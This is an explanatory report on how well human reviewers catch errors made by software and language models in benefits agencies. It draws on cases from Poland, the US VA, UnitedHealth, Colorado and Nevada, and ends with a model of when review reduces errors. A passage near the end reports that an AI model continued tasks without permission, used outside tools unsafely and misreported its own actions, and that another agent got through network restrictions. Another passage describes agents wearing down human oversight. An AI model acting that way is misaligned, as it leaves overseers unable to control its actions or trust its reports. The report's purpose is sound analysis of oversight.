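De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish between diagnosis, where a person could in principle find out the answer, and prediction, where nobody can yet know it. Most studies of automation bias involve diagnosis, as when pilots fail to notice a fault. In studies of prediction, people more often ignore advice that would have helped them.

A reviewer in a benefits office therefore has the best chance of catching the software's errors when the question is about the present or the past. She can investigate whether a claimant was married in 1978, for example. If she overrides the software's estimate of whether he will hide earnings next year, she is replacing one guess with another, because there is no answer yet to find.

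She also needs a source that the software hasn't already filtered. The call workers had the caller's own words and the original records. VA's employees had the medical records too, but the summary sheet gave them less reason to open them. (A reviewer's caseload also affects whether she has time to look.)

Even with good evidence, a reviewer may need to know the law well enough to tell whether a warning applies, as the foot pain case shows. Having decided claims without the software probably helps, and she would learn from feedback on her earlier overrides which rules she tends to misread.

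A reviewer will miss some errors however carefully she reads each file. For example, a model that refuses slightly too many applicants from one ethnic group can give a plausible reason for every refusal. An analyst comparing thousands of decisions is much more likely to find this pattern.

An employee who opens Rosa's file can look for the marriage record and find it missing. If the agency instead asks whether Rosa's fraud score should be 60 or 83, the employee has almost no basis for choosing. She would do better to ignore the score and ask Rosa where she got married.

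## What gives a reviewer real control?

An employee who asks Rosa where she got married needs time to read the answer and the power to change the award. The employee has to know what counts as proof of a foreign marriage, and needs a source for that other than the software's summary. She shouldn't have to fear for her job if she disagrees with the software. An agency can promise human review of every claim without providing any of this.

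### Four conditions for effective oversight

A group of German researchers in computer science, law, psychology and philosophy has tried to define when oversight works. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can change the system's result or its effects.
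- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the case, the system and her own options.
- **Self-control:** she can decide what to do, keep her attention on the task and follow through.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to prevent harm and do the job properly.

The group holds that moral responsibility also requires the first three. If Rosa's reviewer had no way to find out that the marriage record was missing, or if the payment went out regardless of what she typed, then on this account she was not responsible for the mistake, and the agency would be wrong to blame her for signing.

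The practical needs of a reviewer in a benefits office fit these conditions fairly well, but the evidence for them varies a lot.

| What the reviewer needs | Condition it mainly serves | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Epistemic access | Workload figures and staff accounts |
| Independent information | Epistemic access | Experiments and real cases |
| Authority to change the result | Causal power | Follows almost from the definition |
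| Freedom from penalty | Fitting intentions | Override statistics, staff accounts and allegations in lawsuits |
| Skill | Epistemic access | Studies of doctors, pilots and accountants |

Self-control also matters, although the table has no row for it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who monitors a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that an ordinary person's mind wanders. A reviewer whose software is right 98 times in 100 has a similar job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends giving reviewers stimulating work and some autonomy, but bases this on design workshops and theories of work, not on how many errors reviewers caught.

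The definition is deliberately vague about how much knowledge is "sufficient" and which intentions are "fitting", because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. This vagueness makes the definition hard to test, since any error a reviewer misses can be explained by saying she didn't know enough. The four conditions are therefore more useful as a checklist for designing a job than as a way to predict who will catch mistakes.

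An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) supports part of the theory. Participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than those with one. An employee who can't affect a case's outcome may likewise feel less informed about it, though the finding concerns how people saw their own role, not how well they spotted errors.

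### Why Polish counsellors rarely changed a profile

Poland's job centres show what can happen when staff have the power to disagree but little else. In 2014 they began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, write that people in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. The third profile, for those with the lowest "employment potential", included about a third of the unemployed. Most of them got no help because job centres hardly ever ran the programs meant for them.

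The software scored the answers to 24 questions. It filled in eight from existing records, such as age and education, and a counsellor asked the rest in an interview. She could then change the profile if she thought it was wrong.

According to the labor ministry, 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, but together they had changed only 0.58 percent of all profiles.

A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification, which took time and which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded every change. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider results in detail, and that they also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

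The counsellors were short of time. In 2014 the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people, and the average profiling interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes. In 2015, 69 percent of interviews took four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds per question.

In a government evaluation, 80 percent of the job centres said the system should change, and 44 percent called profiling useless in their daily work. So they didn't seem to think the software was nearly always right, which is another possible explanation for a low override rate.

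Another explanation is that the counsellors had some control, because they could influence the result by choosing which answers to enter. The software listed 22 reasons why someone might find it difficult to get work, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among them. One counsellor said she ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person if she thought the real problem was the lack of an address. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

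The official override rate of 0.58 percent would not include changes that counsellors made by adjusting the answers. Counsellors therefore had more control over the outcome than the rate suggests, but nobody could check how they used it. The ministry advised them to hide the list of answers from the person they were interviewing, so that person couldn't correct a wrong answer. The person also had no right to appeal the profile. A counsellor who steered a homeless man into the third profile cut him off from most forms of help.

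The ministry's training materials also allowed counsellors to override a profile if they sensed that a claimant's attitude didn't match his answers. This treated the override mainly as a defense against dishonest claimants, when it could also have been a way to correct the software.

Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, groups the influences on Polish counsellors' oversight into policy, organization, professionalism and technology. She notes that earlier research focused on the limits of human cognition, such as automation bias. The counsellors may have had that bias too, but training them to resist it would not have given them longer interviews or stopped them worrying about their supervisors.

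Polish counsellors faced both fear and haste, so the figures can't be used to separate the two effects. Poland withdrew the system in 2019, after its constitutional court objected that the government, rather than parliament, had decided what data the software could use.

### Should a reviewer have to justify disagreeing?

The Dutch study *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) raises the same worry about Avola, a tool that applies the rules on welfare eligibility and advises municipal caseworkers. In its public register of algorithms, the municipality stresses that a caseworker makes the final decision. The researchers consulted eight people from the municipality, the municipal ombudsman's office and civil society groups to find out what the register left out.

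One participant from a civil society group objected that the register couldn't show the conditions in which caseworkers made those decisions. The participant suggested that caseworkers might have had little time to disagree with Avola, and might have had to write a report for quality staff whenever they did. This concern is reasonable, but it was one outsider's guess. No caseworkers took part in the study, so the study can't show whether they face this pressure.

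The study found a gap in the municipality's assessment of Avola. When asked how it measured errors, the municipality said that they happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached". Without that number, the municipality can't tell whether caseworkers who accept Avola's advice are right to do so or are afraid to reject it.

Sterz and colleagues see arguments for and against making reviewers explain their decisions. A reviewer who knows she may have to explain herself will probably read more carefully. But if she must file a report only when she overrides the system, and doubts that she can justify herself well, she may accept a result she believes is wrong.

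Requiring a reason doesn't always deter staff from overriding software. VA staff had to give one for each override of the disability software, and still made about 50,800 overrides in six months. The comparison with Polish profiling is loose because the work is very different. The requirements also differed. VA had stopped reviewing individual overrides, and for some kinds of override, staff only had to pick a reason from a list. Polish counsellors had to type a justification that the ministry might read. Who reads the reason and what happens next may matter more than whether staff must give one.

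Under VA's approach, staff whose overrides nobody checked kept misreading the rule on repeat medical exams. They needed someone to correct their mistakes without punishing reasonable disagreement. An agency could also ask reviewers to briefly explain why they accepted some results, so that agreeing isn't always less work than overriding.

### Does VA leave its staff enough time?

A House subcommittee discussed VA's use of automation for disability claims on July 13, 2026. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* reports that Robert Orifici, a senior technology official at VA, assured lawmakers that "a trained VA employee" decides every disability claim.

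Representative Nikki Budzinski, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that VA had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, which made it harder to keep a person in the loop. She also said that VA gives employees unreliable tools and routinely punishes those who miss its "production standards", the amount of work it expects from them.

If each lost examiner had worked 1,700 hours a year, together they would have worked about 4.6 million hours, or roughly an hour and a half for each of the 3 million compensation and pension claims that VA completed in fiscal 2025. This probably overstates the time lost per claim, because Budzinski's figure may not allow for people VA hired in the same period, and VA has also made overtime mandatory.

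Automation could make up for some of the lost hours. About 80 percent of VA's 600,000 pending claims were waiting for evidence. If software gathers that evidence reliably, examiners can spend more of their day weighing it. Budzinski argued that the opposite was happening, because the tools often produced incorrect information and examiners felt like unpaid software testers. FedScoop gives no figures to settle the disagreement, such as how long examiners now spend on a decision.

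Even when the tools work well, reviewers gain time only if their managers let them keep it. Suppose an examiner has to finish six claims in an eight-hour day, or 80 minutes per claim. A tool that saves her 30 minutes a claim would let her read the medical records more closely. But if VA then raises the target to nine or ten claims, she is as rushed as before and now also depends on the tool.

A productivity target can also discourage a reviewer from overriding the tool, even if no supervisor minds when she does. Accepting the tool's summary takes a minute, while checking it against a long medical file could take two hours and make her miss the target.

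Reviewers clearly need more than the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each refusal, because nobody could assess a patient's needs that quickly. It is much harder to say whether an examiner needs 40 minutes or 80. We can't tell from the Polish figures or the VA hearing, because neither includes a comparison of how many errors staff caught with more time and with less.

### Information from outside the software

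At the same hearing, Sterling Thomas, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, asked for both reliable data and a human in the loop. Even a reviewer with plenty of time won't find an error if everything she reads comes from the software that made the error.

The evidence for this condition is stronger than for the others. When the Allegheny County call workers had a caller's account and the original records, they noticed many risk scores that were too low. VA staff who relied on blood pressure summaries did worse, although unclear guidance also misled them.

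Sterz and colleagues explain that thinking about a case before seeing the machine's answer can help because a score can act as an anchor. A judge who has just seen a "high risk" label, for example, tends to notice the facts that fit it. But people like a system less when it makes them think first.

A newer technique, conformal prediction, gives the reviewer a short list of answers instead of one. The software builds the list so that it contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. The system can act by itself if the list has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had to choose from the list made more accurate decisions on certain tasks.

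For Rosa, the list might contain "wife" and "former wife", so the reviewer would at least know there is something to find out. But at 95 percent, about one list in 20 leaves out the right answer. If Rosa and Daniel never legally married and the list doesn't include that possibility, a reviewer who must choose from it can't give the right answer, even if she has proof.

The Polish counsellors had a similar problem. A man could tell his counsellor that he was homeless, but the form had nowhere to record it, even though this information was independent and highly relevant.

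### Staff who cannot change the result

Guardian Australia has reported that assessors for Support at Home, Australia's national home-care program for older people, can't override the classification an algorithm gives an applicant, even if they think it is wrong. Under the program, which began in November 2025, an assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers into a standard tool. The algorithm then assigns the classification, which determines how much funding the person gets. An applicant who disagrees can ask for a review.

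The same outlet reported in December 2025 that Australia planned something similar for its National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support. Software would generate each person's budget, and staff would have no discretion to change it. The report described a plan, so it can't show how the system works in practice.

An assessor who can't override a result lacks causal power over it, however skilled she is, and no experiment is needed to show this. Sterz and colleagues also warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A comment box that nobody reads would be another example.

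There is still a case for removing the override. A fixed formula gives two people with the same needs the same funding, whereas assessors may be more generous to applicants who are articulate or have a persistent son or daughter. If the formula is wrong, the government can correct it for everyone.

But the formula can only treat people fairly if it includes what matters about them. Suppose a woman with dementia can wash and dress herself but sometimes leaves the gas on. If the algorithm gives too little weight to that danger, an honest assessor has to record the answers and watch her get too little help, while a less scrupulous one might falsely record that she can't dress herself. Poland's experience suggests that some staff would do this, which would make the data less reliable and bring back the inconsistency the government wanted to remove.

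Someone other than the assessor could have the authority to change results, as long as that person can act before the woman goes without care. For example, a senior clinician could decide cases that assessors refer, and those decisions would show the government where the formula fails. A right to review is a weaker safeguard for people with dementia, because they may not realize that their classification is wrong.

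### When disagreeing costs money

A dispute over the software nH Predict concerns an allegation that reviewers could depart from its forecasts only by risking their jobs. The software compares a patient with similar patients to estimate how long she will need care in a nursing facility after leaving the hospital. NaviHealth, owned by UnitedHealth Group, used it for patients in private Medicare Advantage plans.

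In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 3 percent of the software's forecast, and had later tightened the limit to 1 percent. The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota that month, alleging that it disciplined and fired employees who departed from the forecasts, even when patients needed more care.

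If the software forecasts a 20-day stay, a margin of 3 percent is about 14 hours, and 1 percent is less than five. An employee held to either margin for each patient would have no real discretion. If the target applied to her average, she could let one patient stay three days longer only if others went home earlier than forecast, so she would be weighing one patient's recovery against another's.

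UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It says the tool helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need, and that the company decides coverage under Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. If so, the company had less reason to make employees follow the tool's forecast, but a court would have to establish whether it made them do so.

The Senate's October 2024 report found that the refusal rate for care after a hospital stay at UnitedHealth's insurance arm more than doubled between 2020 and 2022. Its refusal rate for nursing facilities was about nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. These figures are consistent with pressure on staff, but the company could also have tightened its criteria in other ways.

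The complaint says that patients won about 90 percent of their appeals but only about 0.2 percent of members appealed. Families with the strongest cases were probably the most likely to appeal, so the share of wrongful refusals among everyone else could be much lower. The 90 percent figure is therefore not the software's error rate, though people often quote it as one.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed five of the families' seven claims but let them pursue claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. As in the Cigna case, the insurer's own documents mattered because they stated that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The case then moved to the exchange of evidence. The ruling did not decide whether the targets existed or whether anyone lost care because of them.

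A federal program now gives some reviewers' employers an open financial interest in refusals. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. Technology companies use AI and other software to screen requests for treatments that CMS considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some knee surgery. CMS pays each company a share of what Medicare saves when the company prevents unnecessary care.

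Only a licensed clinician can deny a treatment, and she also has the authority to approve it. But her employer may earn more if she denies it. Sterz and colleagues describe a related role conflict, in which one person must both prevent unfairness and meet an opposing business goal.

CMS has reasons for paying this way. A company with a flat fee has little incentive to look for waste, and unnecessary surgery harms patients as well as taxpayers. CMS also adjusts the payments for quality, and doctors can resubmit a request after a refusal. The payments go to the company and needn't affect a clinician who has a fixed salary and no target, so it is worth knowing whether she has a target.

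WISeR's first year ends in December 2026, so CMS can't yet have a full year of results. Even when it does, the savings alone won't show that the reviews were sound, because the government also saves money when a clinician wrongly refuses care. For now, the case against paying for savings rests mostly on the incentive and the families' allegations about nH Predict.

### Can people check work they no longer do?

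Reviewers can also lose control gradually, by forgetting how to do the work. The clearest measurement comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and his colleagues studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 percent a few months afterwards.

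The doctors were experienced, and the drop was quick. But the researchers did not assign the AI at random, so a change in the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop.

Research on pilots suggests that some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and his colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with less and less automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position, working out the next step and recognizing a failed instrument. A benefits reviewer mostly needs mental skills like these.

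*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes the closest case to benefits work, an accounting firm whose staff had relied for years on software to do part of their job. As the accountants came to trust the software, they paid less attention to what it was doing and whether its output was right. Their skills faded, which made them depend on it more, and the loss could go unnoticed because the software kept producing the accounts.

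None of these studies measured whether benefits staff lose the ability to check a claim. In its summary of the Allegheny County research, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that overriding a tool is more feasible for people who have made the same decisions without it. But the research didn't compare the call workers with colleagues who had never worked without the tool.

The risk of reviewers losing their skills probably depends on which part of the work the software takes over. VA employees in Philadelphia still decide the survivors' claims that VA's system can't grant, so they regularly read conflicting medical evidence. They are probably less likely to forget how to do this than a disability examiner who works from a machine's summary every day. Forgetting how to calculate a payment by hand matters less, because the examiner can check the answer with another calculator.

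Experience alone doesn't keep a reviewer accurate, as VA's wrong overrides on repeat exams show. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who had seen a system make mistakes during training became better at spotting them later. An agency could build its training around real errors, such as confusing two kinds of hypertension. It could also have each reviewer decide a few claims a month from the original documents before seeing the software's output.

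## Does review still work when a language model reads the file?

An examiner who works from the original documents can notice what the software got wrong. Some benefits agencies now use language models to do part of that reading. The model summarizes the evidence in the file and may draft the decision. The examiner then checks the model's work but sees only the evidence the model selected.

### The breathing test on page 412

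Suppose Martin, a former welder, claims a disability benefit for lung disease. He qualifies if any valid breathing test puts his lung capacity below 50 percent of normal. His 600-page file contains three test results. Two, from his family doctor, are 58 and 56 percent. The third, from a hospital, is 44 percent and is on page 412, in a poor scan.

The model misses the third test result, on page 412. Its summary lists the first two results, links each one to the right page, and adds that Martin can walk to the shops. The draft decision refuses his claim because neither result is low enough. The examiner follows both links and confirms the numbers. Everything on her screen is true, but it doesn't show her that there was a third test.

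If the model had misread 46 as 56, she could have caught the mistake in seconds by following the link. To catch the omission, she has to search the other pages for something she doesn't know is there. VA's blood pressure tool also left out evidence when it listed only two of a veteran's three readings, although that veteran received too much.

The model could also include the third test in its draft but attribute the low result to a chest infection Martin had that month. An examiner who knows that infections lower results may accept this explanation without opening the hospital's note, which records that the infection had cleared before the test.

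Asking the model to explain its answer may not help the reviewer. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) cites experiments in which models gave coherent step-by-step reasons that often didn't reflect what had determined their answers.

Martin may be a better check than either of them, because he remembers going to the hospital. If the agency sends him the list of evidence before it refuses his claim, he can ask why the third test is missing. But he has to be well enough to read the list and realize that the test matters.

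### The argument from policing

In a July 2026 paper, Relins and Birks, who study policing at the University of Leeds, argue that a public service can't have both the savings and meaningful review once a language model does the analysis.

One argument starts with older tools built for one task, such as a program that scores the risk of reoffending. An officer who receives a score uses what she knows about the person to decide whether it makes sense, without checking the calculation. A language model, however, writes the analysis she would otherwise have written herself. To find an error in it, she must either already know the right analysis, in which case she didn't need the model, or work it out, which repeats the work the model was supposed to save. By this argument, she saves time only to the extent that she checks less.

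They add that a risk score looks like something to evaluate, while a well-written report looks like a colleague's work. A colleague's good reasoning is some guide to a good conclusion, but how well a language model writes may have little to do with whether its conclusion is right.

Relins and Birks want police forces to use single-task tools where they can, and to pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers develop ways to test them on particular police tasks. Their paper is a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed. It gives a good reason to expect review to be difficult, but it reports no experiment, so it can't show how often reviewers fail.

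### Does the argument hold for benefits?

In benefits work, checking an analysis often takes less time than producing it, contrary to what the argument assumes. Finding Martin's test results in 600 pages might take two hours, while confirming a figure linked to its source takes ten seconds. Many benefit decisions also have a right answer that someone can look up, which assessments of a suspect have less often. Ordinary software can recalculate the payment from the facts in the draft and flag any difference.

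Language models may also help write that software. The Beeck Center at Georgetown University tested them on turning benefits policy into code. They did better when the policy's logic was simple and the instructions were detailed, and the center concluded that people still had to review the output. But even perfect code can only test the facts it receives, so it would also refuse Martin if it received results of 58 and 56 percent.

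Relins and Birks's argument is therefore much stronger for omissions than for misstatements. An agency can still reduce the problem when it knows in advance which evidence matters. A separate search could list every page that mentions a breathing test, so the examiner would look at perhaps a dozen pages. Poorly scanned pages could defeat that search too, so the list should include any that are unreadable. The search would do little for a claimant whose case depends on a neighbor's letter about how often he falls. The policing argument also applies almost unchanged when two doctors disagree, because the examiner has to read both reports to judge whether the draft treats them fairly.

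An agency can also have examiners spend more time on refusals than on grants. Suppose 100 files would take three hours each to decide by hand, or 300 hours in total, and the model drafts 60 grants and 40 refusals. If examiners spend 20 minutes on each grant but read the whole file before each refusal, they need 140 hours. This saves more than half the time, and examiners still have a fair chance of finding evidence deep in a file before they refuse a claim. However, the grants get a weaker check, including those that pay too little.

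So the choice is less stark than Relins and Birks suggest. Saving time does leave some pages unread, but the agency can decide which claimants bear that risk.

### Nevada, Utah and the disability insurers

In 2024, Nevada's unemployment agency had a backlog of more than 10,000 appeals. According to American City and County's *Nevada has a large backlog of unemployment benefits appeals* (2024), the state signed a $1 million contract for a Google system that analyzes transcripts of appeal hearings and recommends a decision. Work that took an employee up to three hours could take as little as five minutes with the system. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, promised that a person would review every recommendation.

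Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services raised much the same objection two years before Relins and Birks. In Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals*, she argues that the savings appear only "if the review is very cursory".

Handling 10,000 appeals takes 30,000 hours at three hours each and about 830 hours at five minutes each. Nobody can check a decision against a hearing transcript in five minutes, so if that figure includes the review, Shah is right. If it covers only the drafting, the saving depends on how long the review takes, and neither account includes that time. The five-minute figure was also a forecast, with no results yet to support it.

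Whether review works may depend on who does it. An official who held the hearing can compare the draft with what she heard, but a colleague who wasn't there can check it only by reading the transcript.

Utah also lets a model collect some of the evidence. *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026), from the vendor Novatio Solutions, describes a system that uses Google's Gemini model to question people who claim unemployment benefits. The system then writes case summaries, timelines and "relevant legal insights" for the adjudicators who decide the claims. A state official said he believed it could reduce follow-up calls to claimants.

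Those calls take time, but they let an adjudicator hear about things that the system's questions didn't cover. If a woman quit her job after her manager threatened her, but the questions didn't cover threats, her file won't contain that evidence. The announcement promises that adjudicators will keep full oversight but gives no accuracy figures.

It is harder to find out how private disability insurers use AI. The Integrated Benefits Institute (IBI), which researches employee benefits, surveyed 502 people who make benefits decisions for employers. IBI's *Infographic* on AI in claims management reports that 56.8 percent recognized claims adjudication as one of the ways their insurers or administrators use AI. This figure measures what employers know, not the share of insurers that use AI to decide claims.

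About 62 percent of respondents were comfortable with AI deciding claims automatically, but 98 percent wanted safeguards, mainly human review of denials. Although 72 percent had asked their vendors about AI, fewer than half had any contract terms on it. Without such terms, an employer that wants a person to review denials has little to enforce. A contract that requires human review should also specify whether the reviewer reads the file or only the summary.

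### A randomized trial in Colorado

The best test of a language model inside a benefits agency comes from Colorado. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with the state's labor department on claims where a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended. Adjudicators have to send questions to both sides, and many keep their own collections to copy from.

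The researchers' system reads the first statements and suggests topics, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator picks topics and adds instructions, and a second model drafts the questions. She can edit, delete or add to them. In the trial on real past claims, the researchers compared the model alone, adjudicators using the model, and adjudicators working unaided. The department's quality staff judged the results.

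The system's questions were much better than those in the historical files, and adjudicators rated it highly. But adjudicators who used it worked no better or faster than those who didn't. The system may have made different adjudicators' work more alike.

If the model beat the old files but not the control group, the control group must also have done better than the old files. Perhaps its members had more time than usual, or took more care because they knew someone would grade them. An agency that compared the model only with its old files would have credited the model with an improvement its staff could make without it.

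The trial found no time savings, as Relins and Birks would predict if staff read the drafts properly, though it didn't test that explanation. Privacy rules limited the researchers to models that could run inside the state's own computer system, so a stronger model might do better.

### What wrong suggestions cost

Colorado's trial measured whether a tool helps on average. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) measured the gains from good suggestions and the losses from bad ones separately.

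Researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of traveling to a medical appointment. Some caseworkers saw no suggestions, while the others saw one per question, presented as a chatbot's answer. The researchers had written right and wrong versions in advance, so they could set how accurate each caseworker's "chatbot" was.

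| Suggestions shown | Number of caseworkers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% correct | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% correct | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% correct | 51 | 76% |

Even poor suggestions raised the caseworkers' average accuracy, because they were often wrong on their own. But on the easiest questions, where a reviewer had the best chance of correcting the machine, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. If 75 out of 100 caseworkers would answer such a question correctly unaided, only about 25 would after seeing the wrong answer.

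Caseworkers also rejected correct suggestions. On the hardest questions, those whose suggestions were all correct scored 65 percent, far above the 22 percent that people scored alone, but they could have scored 100 by agreeing every time. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". The caseworkers' scores began to lag once the suggestions were about 80 percent accurate, and the gap became pronounced above 90 percent.

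Nava, a company that makes software for public services, built a real chatbot for these caseworkers that got 85 percent of the study's questions right. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the chatbot improved accuracy by 40 percent on average. This relative gain roughly matches the increase of 21 percentage points, from a base of 49 percent, that Gosciak and colleagues found. Caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over the course of a 14-week pilot.

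The researchers asked participants not to look anything up. An examiner with the rulebook and the file open should catch more wrong suggestions than these caseworkers did, if she takes the time to check them. The test therefore shows what happens when someone judges a draft by how plausible it seems, as a hurried reviewer does.

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) found a similar weakness in an experiment with community health workers in India. In clear-cut cases, the workers followed 84.7 percent of a chatbot's correct answers, but also 58.7 percent of its incorrect ones. If each rejection had replaced the chatbot's answer with the opposite one, the workers would have corrected about 41 percent of its errors and reversed about 15 percent of its correct answers. At those rates, review reduces the total number of errors only if the chatbot is wrong more than 27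 percent of the time, and an agency is unlikely to buy a chatbot with that error rate.

### How agents push people out of the loop

The caseworkers judged one answer at a time. An agent may take dozens of steps on one claim, such as opening records, comparing dates and filling in forms, and a person has to follow them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this oversight wears down the people who do it.

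They describe an agent that produces more material than anyone can read and keeps asking for approval, so the person reviewing it starts to click through the requests. Because the agent now does the work, she gets less practice and becomes worse at spotting mistakes. If the developer then trains the agent on her approvals, the training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes the next mistake harder to notice.

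The August 2026 paper draws on earlier research and has no experiment of its own. Some of the evidence is closely relevant. Experienced programmers who supervised coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests. Other evidence is weaker, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, because writing an essay is very different from checking a claim. None of the examples comes from a benefits office.

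Mitchell and colleagues present the last stage, feedback through training, as a possibility. It depends on whether the developer trains on the approvals, so an agency could prevent it by barring the vendor from training on them.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent requires her to authorize actions in a plan already under way. That is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but examiners may still be able to learn which steps deserve attention.

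### Source links and reading first

Vendors often offer links to source documents as the remedy for unreliable summaries. Answers from Nava PBC's chatbot include direct citations to sources that Nava has vetted. Links make misstatements much easier to check if someone opens them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people treated the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. In Martin's case, the examiner opened every link and still reached the wrong answer.

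An agency could add a list of the pages that the summary didn't use, with test results and doctors' letters at the top. None of these studies tested such a list, but it is meant to help reviewers catch omissions, which links can't reveal.

A California employment law shows how hard it is to write this check into law. Hunton's *California Expands Workplace AI Regulation* explains that from July 2027, an employer who relies mainly on an automated system to fire or discipline someone must have a reviewer corroborate the decision with supporting information. The law also bars the employer from relying on output that turns out to be incomplete. If benefits law had the same rule, Martin's examiner could corroborate both listed results and honestly believe that she had complied. The ban on incomplete output would protect Martin only if someone discovered that the output had left something out.

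There is better evidence for having the examiner record her own view before she sees the draft, so that the draft can't anchor her judgment. Her view may still be wrong. The unaided caseworkers in Los Angeles got about half their questions wrong, so a disagreement with the draft is a reason to look again but doesn't prove the draft wrong.

Reading everything first would also use up the time the agency hoped to save. It would be faster for the examiner to answer only the decisive question from the documents. Before opening Martin's draft, she would look for his breathing tests and write down the lowest valid result. If she finds the 44, she will see right away that the draft omits it.

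### Agents that can pay or change records

A mistaken draft does no harm until someone acts on it, but an agent with access to the payment system could stop Martin's benefit or send it to the wrong bank account before anyone checks its work.

VA's rules-based system already pays survivors automatically, but it can take only the steps its programmers wrote. An agent built on a language model chooses its own steps, so an agency can't list them all and test them beforehand.

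Even developers have trouble keeping agents within their instructions. In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, internal tests found that the model could continue a task without asking the user's permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that it sometimes failed to report its actions accurately.

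OpenAI wasn't testing benefit claims, and it held the model back because of these results. But a benefits agency would be unwise to rely on telling an agent to ask first, or to treat the agent's account of its work as the official record, which the payment system should keep instead.

The payment system can also enforce the limits. An agent's account might let it read files and prepare an award, but not release money, change bank details or close a claim. These limits hold even when the examiner is tired or the agent's explanation sounds persuasive. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such limits and a required check before any consequential step. They also want to reserve approvals for decisions that need judgment. An examiner who gets 40 requests per claim will probably stop reading them, but she might read one that arrives just before the money is released.

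None of these sources reports a trial in a benefits office, so the case for these limits rests on engineering logic and incidents elsewhere. Technical barriers can fail too. Digital Trends reports that another OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. An agency could therefore also cap how much an agent's account can prepare for payment each day, and briefly delay the release of payments so that staff can cancel mistakes.

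A cap on payments would not protect Martin if the agent wrongly stopped his benefit. The agency should also require a person's approval before stopping a benefit, and keep paying him until someone has read the file.

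## How much review is enough, and how can it be tested?

Having someone review Martin's file before his benefit stops takes staff time, and it protects him only if the reviewer is more likely to catch a mistake than to make a new one. An agency can estimate both probabilities before deciding how many files to review, and can check those estimates by testing its reviewers.

### When does review reduce errors?

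Review reduces errors only if e × d is greater than (1 − e) × f, where e is the software's error rate, d is the reviewer's detection rate, and f is the reviewer's false override rate.

The table applies this to 1,000 claims and a reviewer who catches half the errors but wrongly changes 3 percent of correct decisions. These inputs are illustrative and don't describe any real agency.

| | Software wrong in 2% of claims | Software wrong in 20% of claims |
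|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 20 | 200 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 10 | 100 |
| Correct decisions she spoils | about 29 | 24 |
| Errors after review | about 39 | 124 |

She nearly doubles the number of errors with the better software, but removes more than a third of them with the worse software. She adds as many errors as she removes when the software's error rate is f ÷ (d + f), or about 5.7 percent. Below that rate, she does more harm than good if every error counts the same.

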